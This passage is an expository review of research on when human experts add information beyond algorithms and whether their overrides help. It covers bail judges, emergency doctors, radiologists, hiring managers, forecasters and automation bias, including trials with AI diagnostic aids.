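Before combining its experts' judgement with an algorithm, an organisation would want to know whether the experts have useful information that the algorithm lacks. Comparing their accuracy can't show this, because experts may have such information and still be less accurate if they use the recorded facts badly. In the study of emergency patients, Alur and colleagues therefore tested whether the doctors' decisions were related to outcomes among patients whom the score didn't distinguish.

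They searched for pairs of patients who matched on all nine of the score's inputs. No algorithm that uses only those inputs can distinguish the two patients in a pair. If the doctors knew nothing more, swapping their decisions within a pair would be as likely to reduce errors as to add them. The researchers gave each pair a 50% chance of having its decisions swapped, counted the errors, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then checked how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones.

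With 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors and only 2 would have removed them. Such a result would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the doctors were using information that the nine inputs did not contain. They may have considered whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

The other 956 pairs carried no information, because the doctor treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. The test therefore gives strong evidence that the doctors knew something beyond the score, but doesn't measure how much that knowledge helped. A better algorithm might capture some of it, since the score reduces blood pressure and other readings to a few broad bands. However, Alur and colleagues report similar results with other versions of the inputs. Admission itself could also make an urgent procedure more likely, which would make the doctors look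 better informed than they were. The researchers think this effect is small because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure.

Exact matching also runs out of data quickly. In a follow-up, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the patients by the same nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. They proposed grouping cases that no algorithm in a chosen family can usefully tell apart. Within each group, the covariance between any of those algorithms' predictions and the outcome (a measure of how closely they move together) is at most some small number α. If the expert's predictions still track the outcome within a group, a simple formula based on them beats every algorithm in the family there. Its mean squared error is lower by at least

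4 × (covariance of the outcome and the expert's prediction)² − 2α

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the idea to eight algorithms that check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. For 148 of 500 X-rays, all eight algorithms gave a positive answer. On these 148, three radiologists outperformed every algorithm, as measured by how strongly their answers correlated with the majority diagnosis of five other radiologists. But this measure gives a score of zero to anything that returns the same answer for every case. Every algorithm therefore scored zero on these X-rays, and the radiologists needed only a little skill to outperform them.

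The break-even rule is a harder test. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 X-rays were positive and 42 were negative. If each radiologist's reading had replaced the algorithms' answer, the results would have been:

| Radiologist | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Second | 49 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| Third | 15 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

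Overrides chosen at random would have been right 28% of the time. The radiologists' overrides were right 41% to 53% of the time, so they saw something the algorithms missed. But if all errors counted equally, two of the radiologists would barely have improved on the algorithms and the third would have made the results worse. They might do better in a clinic, where they could also examine the patient.

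The test is harder to interpret when experts act to change an outcome as well as predict it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used software that flagged students at risk of failing. The advisers recorded 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. For five of these, the advisers' choice of whom to help was related to students' later grades or continued enrolment, even after the researchers accounted for facts available to an algorithm. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances that the software did not record.

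This suggests that the advisers used private information, but it can't show that their help worked. For example, an adviser might learn that a student can't pay her fees and refer her to the financial aid office, and the student might drop out anyway. The referral would still count as evidence of expertise because it was related to the outcome, even though it didn't affect it. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no analysis of such records alone, however many there are, can establish that experts directed their help well.

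## When people overrule an algorithm, are they right?

In most of the courts and firms where researchers have been able to check, people's overrides made decisions worse on average. But a minority of people overrule well, and a judge in one Wisconsin county probably did better than the algorithm's recommendations would have.

Bail overrides are hard to check because of the selective labels problem. When a judge releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, the court later sees how that person behaves, but when she detains someone it recommended releasing, no one learns how that person would have behaved if released.

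Looking only at released defendants doesn't solve the problem, because judges chose whom to release. Suppose judges detain the more dangerous low-scoring defendants, perhaps because a file mentions threats to a witness. The low-scoring defendants who remain free are then safer than low-scoring defendants in general, so the algorithm looks better than it is.

Considering every possible outcome for detained defendants doesn't narrow the answer much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) assumed first that none of the detained defendants would have broken the terms of release, and then that all of them would have. Under these assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

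Researchers get better evidence by comparing judges who receive cases almost at random, or by randomising whether the judge sees the algorithm's score.

### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest risk, about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

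An override doesn't always mean that the judge disagrees about the risk. A strict judge might accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants from safest to riskiest and simply release fewer of them. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the same number of people with the lowest scores

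Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again. If only 13% of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her overrides raised the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points.

Some of those 80 lowest-scoring defendants will be people she detained, so the researchers still had to estimate how many of them would have committed misconduct if released. They could do this because the judges worked in rotation, which made the assignment of judges nearly random among defendants arrested at the same place and time. If one judge released everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those she released below that score would be a good estimate for all defendants below it, including those whom stricter judges detained.

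Few judges are that lenient at every score, so the researchers extrapolated. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, drew a straight line through the 62 points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this at other cut-offs to cover the range of the judges' release rates.

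At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The standard error for that share is 14 points, so the true share could be close to half or to nearly all. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in their 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

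The judges appear to have done worse than chance. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained people would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges tended to detain people who were safer than the ones they let go. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points.

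Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. By the same figures, though, releasing the other 170 of every 1,000 defendants would have raised the number who committed misconduct from about 132 to 147.

### Could the estimate be wrong?

The estimate depends on extending a straight line beyond most of the data. When the researchers used a curve instead, the estimate for all defendants fell from 14.7% to 13.5%, which makes the judges look worse. In another check, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and allowed for every possible outcome among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

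The judges may also have cared about something other than the total amount of misconduct. For example, a judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent a few violent crimes. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Less accurate judges might also have been giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did. However, the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy were also more likely to beat it on fairness, so such a trade-off doesn't explain the result.

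The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is reasonable to grade them on that risk. The same method would be much less informative about sentencing, where judges may also weigh punishment and other aims.

A more accurate algorithm would have widened the gap. A machine-learning model the researchers trained on the same inputs reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average, and an estimated 95% of judges did worse than that model.

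### What the better judges did differently

The results for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10% with confidence. Angelova and colleagues therefore put a judge in the "low-skill" group if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and called the rest "high-skill". The low-skill judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the high-skill judges reduced it by 1.5 points.

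These differences were too consistent to be just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half.

High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. They released similar proportions of defendants at each score and responded similarly to recorded facts. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than others with the same score. Experience, sex, race, political party and a background as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this figure is uncertain because there were only 62 judges.

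The high-skill and low-skill judges seem to differ mainly in how they used private information. To test this, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models produced nearly identical misconduct rates. The high-skill judges did better than their model, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, and would have made better decisions by applying their own habits more consistently.

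Some of this extra information was in the written report on each defendant. Judges usually decided from that report before the video hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they typically asked the defendant no questions. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much in predicting risk. Low-skill judges were more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim or witness, which did predict misconduct.

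The two groups also set different conditions for release. High-skill judges were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. This complicates the comparison with the algorithm because, if treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from better choices about whom to release.

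Low-skill judges also became stricter after hearing the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the crime was little evidence of how the next defendants would behave. Release rates still fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts, then recovered. The fall was 5.6 points among low-skill judges, and there was no detectable change among high-skill ones. Non-white defendants were 10 points less likely to be released after such a case, while the change for white defendants was less than one point. The defendants whom judges released in this period were no less likely to commit misconduct than those released before.

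In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and a defendant's finances, while low-skill judges said they gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm are worth considering and giving them regular feedback about people they released. They also suggest adding the useful facts to the algorithm, which would make it harder for judges to outperform because it would have some of the information that only they have now.

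### Randomising whether the judge sees the score

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic study saw the scores, so the study can't show whether the scores improved the judges' decisions. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was designed to test this. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the court the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on age and criminal history, in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The score came with a recommendation for either a *signature bond*, which lets the defendant leave without paying, or cash bail.

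Randomisation lets researchers measure a change in accuracy even though many outcomes are missing. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then arrested again | 185 | 190 |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 555 | 570 |
| Cash bail | 260 | 240 |

With the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 5 more people who were later arrested, which adds 5 errors, and to 15 more people who stayed out of trouble. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Since 15 more of them got one with the score, 15 fewer must have received cash bail needlessly. The judge therefore made 10 fewer errors overall with the score, although nobody knows how many needless bail decisions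 there were in either group.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this method to 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published show how often the judge and the tool agreed:

| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
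| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Without the score, the judge disagreed with the tool in about 30% of cases. Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The judge required cash bail about equally often either way (about 25% of the time without the score and 26% with it), so the score mainly changed which defendants had to pay.

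The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested for a new crime, or required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested. They found that showing judges the score made no significant difference to either error or to the two combined.

### Would the tool have done better by itself?

In Dane County, the tool never made decisions alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out how well it would have done on its own. Only the cases where the judge and the tool disagreed matter for this comparison, because when they agreed, they were either both right or both wrong.

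In the group without scores, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and their outcomes are known. The judge set cash bail for another 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done with one. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the 195 were arrested again. The judge would then have been right about 146 of them and the tool about 49, a lead of 97 for the judge. With the other 89 included, that lead would grow to 186 if all of them would have been arrested again on a signature bond, or shrink to 8 if none would have been.

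The researchers calculated such limits from the real outcomes, using both groups to narrow them. They found that following the tool would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. It would also have led to more total errors for non-white defendants, but they could not establish this for defendants as a whole. The judge was clearly better overall only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

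The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and a signature bond. It too chose needless cash bail more often than the judge did. They did not test any of the far more capable models released since.

The interim data contain about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results on the effect of showing the score in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Showing the score again moved decisions somewhat towards the tool's recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the court saw the score and 58% when it did not. But 28% of defendants were arrested for new crimes with the score shown and 27% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.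 Showing the score also had no significant effect on missed court dates, new violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool didn't predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Similar tools are only moderately accurate elsewhere. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools. Given one person who goes on to offend or miss court and one who does not, the tools would give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

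The other explanation is that bail hardly affects behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would commit misconduct under one bail decision but not another. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented little crime by improving bail decisions. This also weakens the accuracy measure, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested after a signature bond, including people who would pay the bail and be arrested anyway.

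### Why the two bail studies disagree

In the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse than the algorithm, while in Dane County the judge probably did better. Both results can be right because the researchers asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations as given, including its threshold for cash bail, which was harsher than the judge's. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge.

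A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make worse recommendations. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested for a new crime if they got signature bonds.

| Who decides | Cash bail | Needless cash bail | New arrests after a signature bond | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool with its own threshold | 36 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Tool limited to the judge's rate | 25 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

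With its own threshold, the tool makes one more error than the judge. If the court requires cash bail only from the 25 people with the highest scores, the tool makes four fewer errors than the judge. The judge's overrides help in this example because they correct a badly chosen threshold, but changing the threshold would work better.

We can't be certain this happened in Dane County, because Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare the judge and the tool at the same rate of cash bail. The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool using local defendants, and its scores predicted misconduct well there, while Dane County used a national tool that seems to have predicted poorly. The Dane County analysis looked mainly at new crime, while the mid-Atlantic study also counted missed court dates. The interim Dane County data cover only one judge. If skill varies as much in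 Wisconsin as it did among the 62 judges, the result could have been quite different with another judge.

Both comparisons matter to a court choosing a policy. A court that plans to follow a tool's recommendations automatically needs to know how they perform at the existing threshold. If the court can choose the threshold, it also needs to know how well the tool ranks people.

### When the algorithm recommends as well as predicts

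The threshold matters even when judges are free to ignore it. After a 2011 Kentucky law recommended against money bail for all but high-risk defendants, lenient decisions rose by about 50%. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows that the recommendation may not account for the whole increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels they already had, which some may have been ignoring.

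Albright estimated how often judges had used the risk labels before the law by comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk. These defendants had different labels but would later get the same recommendation, so a jump in decisions at the cut-off shows the effect of the label. She estimates that judges had used the labels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they hadn't, she concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cut-off for high risk.

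She also examined people facing minor charges who had no previous convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates. A judge learns nothing new about them from a "low risk" label. The rate of lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

This fits Albright's explanation that judges could now share the blame. Before the law, some judges may have agreed with the algorithm that a defendant was low-risk but set money bail to protect themselves from blame, so better predictions would not have changed their decisions. Recommendations seem to matter in other agencies too. Albright cites Hausman (2024) on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

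Judges did not apply Kentucky's recommendation equally. In an earlier paper on the same law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that the law widened the gap between the shares of white and black defendants who avoided money bail. Judges in whiter counties changed their decisions more. Judges were also more likely to override the lenient recommendation for black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

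Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that bail decisions changed markedly after the law, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Judges then gradually returned to their previous habits. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she accounted for different trends across regions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright's result, because defendants told to pay money bail may pay it and go home.

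Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's experience suggests that researchers who measure a tool's effect in its first few months may overestimate how much it will change decisions later.

### Hiring, sales forecasts and stock

Firms also overrule algorithms, for example in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

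The researchers counted an override whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who did this more often hired employees who left sooner. If the overrides had mostly reflected good private information, these employees should have stayed longer.

Hiring also has a selective labels problem, because a firm never sees how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. But managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired the same person later. These employees tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had hired ahead of them. The comparison is imperfect, because applicants who were still available later may differ from those who had gone elsewhere.

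Sales forecasts are much easier to check, because a company can compare both the computer's forecast and the planner's adjusted version with actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average, a better record than that of most judges in the mid-Atlantic study.

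Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts, and small ones often made them worse. This is probably because planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as that a customer has cancelled an order, while a small change may reflect only a feeling that the number looks too low. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which planners more often made when the forecast was already too high. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. A company with similar records could therefore accept large downward adjustments readily and ask planners to justify small or upward ones.

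Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit because a more accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a better decision about what to stock. Their paper, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could normally override a tool that recommended what to stock. They found that letting merchants override the tool reduced profitability by 5.77%.

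The average again hid useful overrides. Merchants' overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced them on mature products. This makes sense if the tool relies on past sales, because a newer product has little sales history and a merchant may know about demand that the data don't yet show. For a mature product, the records already contain most of what the merchant knows. The retailer could therefore let merchants override the tool only on growing products, without working out which merchants have the best judgement.

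## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

Most of the judges and managers who overruled algorithms were rejecting advice they should have taken. But someone who gives an algorithm too little weight overall can still follow it when it is wrong, as the largest experiment with radiologists found.

### Relying on an aid to notice problems

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a flight-simulator experiment that she and two other psychologists published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker, which happened 100 times over eight short flights.

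Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

Students with the aid made omission errors, missing 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also made commission errors, following 65% of the wrong instructions although the gauges or map contradicted them. Only one student made no commission errors.

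The aid still improved the students' overall scores. The published averages imply these numbers of correct responses:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83 | 72 |
| 12 events on which the aid was wrong or silent | 6 | 12 |
| All 100 events | 89 | 84 |

Each event the aid handled correctly added about 0.13 correct responses, and each one it got wrong reduced them by about 0.52. If the students had kept checking as little as they did, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about a fifth of events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design, which is reasonable if the few events the aid misses are the ones that can crash a plane.

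Students with the aid relied on it to monitor the gauges, even though they thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Since they underrated the aid, too much trust doesn't explain their errors. More likely, they stopped looking at the gauges, but Skitka found no improvement in their joystick work, so it isn't clear what they did with the spare attention.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether professional pilots would make the same two errors. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected instrument readings that had never appeared. An organisation therefore can't find out whether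 its reviewers checked the evidence just by asking them afterwards.

### Showing doctors the wrong answer

Radiologists examine each image they receive, so they have less opportunity to stop looking than the students did, but wrong advice still affects them strongly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious such an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 ratings, 12 were wrong.

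| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than the other two groups, but they still got more than half of the images that came with it wrong. All three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right. A hospital whose system is usually correct could therefore see similar results from all its radiologists and not know which of them would catch a mistake.

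Dratsch and colleagues used different images for right and wrong advice, so differences between the images could explain some of the gap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers judged the same images twice, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. Among cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

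The tool's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. On healthy images that the tool wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. Perhaps they found the marks easy to dismiss and treated the rest of the image as clear. That would also explain why they missed cancers in unmarked areas.

Eye-tracking data gave some support to the idea that people look less carefully when they use the tool. On cancers the tool had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, and each look was slightly shorter with the tool. These changes are small compared with the 32-percentage-point fall in cancers caught. Readers may have looked at many of the cancers and decided they were harmless, although an average over the whole image could hide a failure to look at one important spot.

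Language models give fluent reasons for their advice, which could make mistakes harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint on a randomised trial, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

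Three assessors graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which doctors had received the errors. Doctors with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and those with flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger, because those doctors received correct advice on the other three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to protect doctors from its errors.

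The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without a model that is sometimes wrong. Half of the cases in the flawed group contained planted errors, and models newer than GPT-4o may make fewer mistakes. But if mistakes become rarer, doctors will have less practice at catching them.

### Giving up on an algorithm that makes mistakes

Other experiments found people too quick to reject an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as business students' performance, using facts from their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. Others saw a person's forecasts, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to the model's future forecasts or a person's.

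People who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake, possibly because people expect a machine to be nearly perfect but expect a person to make mistakes and improve.

The same researchers later found that a little control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), participants forecast students' results in a maths test and chose whether to use their own forecasts or a model's. Many more chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, which improved their accuracy. The size of the permitted change hardly mattered, and even a limit of a few percentile points was enough. In the workplace, though, a narrow limit would also block the large adjustments that tended to improve sales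 forecasts.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, then received advice and could revise their estimates. People moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

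The two sets of findings are compatible, because the experiments differed in several ways:

- **What people had seen.** Logg and colleagues did not first show participants the algorithm making mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not watched the model were also more willing to choose it.
- **The alternative.** People favoured algorithmic advice over advice from someone else. That preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.
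- **Expertise.** Logg and colleagues also tested professionals who make forecasts regularly. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered.
- **The kind of choice.** Participants in the 2015 experiments had to accept or reject a model outright, whereas those receiving advice could move part of the way towards it.

Doctors are more likely to reject a diagnostic tool's advice because they are experts, compare it with their own opinion and sometimes see it fail. But seeing failures doesn't always turn people away. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced an AI system that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the system was right, or they may have begun to check it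 less, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. Radiologists also varied widely, from rejecting half the flagged clots to accepting almost all of them.

### The experiment with 227 radiologists

To tell good reliance from bad, researchers need to know what a person would have concluded without the advice and how much new information the advice contained. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford.

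Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which made four combinations. The model, CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each of several medical conditions. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each medical condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

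The experiment came in three versions:

- 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget earlier predictions.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

The last two versions show how one radiologist changed her estimate for one patient. Before starting, participants learned how accurate the model was and saw its predictions for 50 example patients. About 60% of participants had already used AI tools in radiology.

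Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them significantly more accurate on average. Clinical history did make them more accurate, reducing the average distance from the specialists' answer by 4%. It contains facts that an X-ray can't show. For example, a cloudy patch may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, blood from a cancer becomes more likely. Radiologists also read such notes in their ordinary work, so they may have known better how to use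 them.

The average effect of the AI was close to zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Its predictions made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability was near zero and less accurate when the prediction was uncertain. They helped radiologists who had been uncertain about a patient but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI. Payments for accuracy, which the researchers assigned at random in two of the versions, made no significant difference.

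### Two mistakes in using the predictions

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how radiologists update their estimates. It uses odds, which are the chance that a patient has a condition divided by the chance that she doesn't:

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the probability of its prediction if the patient has the condition, divided by the probability of that prediction if the patient does not. The weight b measures how much radiologists rely on the AI, and d measures how much they rely on their own reading. A radiologist who combined the two perfectly would set both weights to 1 and count only what the AI adds to her own reading. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight.

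Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1. The AI provides evidence that should multiply the odds by 10, raising the probability to 91%. If she gives that evidence a weight of 0.26, she multiplies the odds by only 1.8 and reports 65%.

This mistake wastes good advice, but it can't explain why the AI made some estimates worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction and stops too early still ends up closer to the best estimate than she began. The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Such double-counting can make people too confident, as discussed earlier, and can also move their estimates in the wrong direction.

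Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's lower estimate reflects a less alarming reading of the same shadow that worried the radiologist. Perhaps only 45% of patients with this pair of estimates have the condition, so she should lower her estimate. But if she treats the 30% as separate evidence, it counts in favor of the condition because it is three times the usual rate, and applying the weights above raises her estimate to 67%.

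In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's estimate and the specialists' answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average across the experiment was 0.22.

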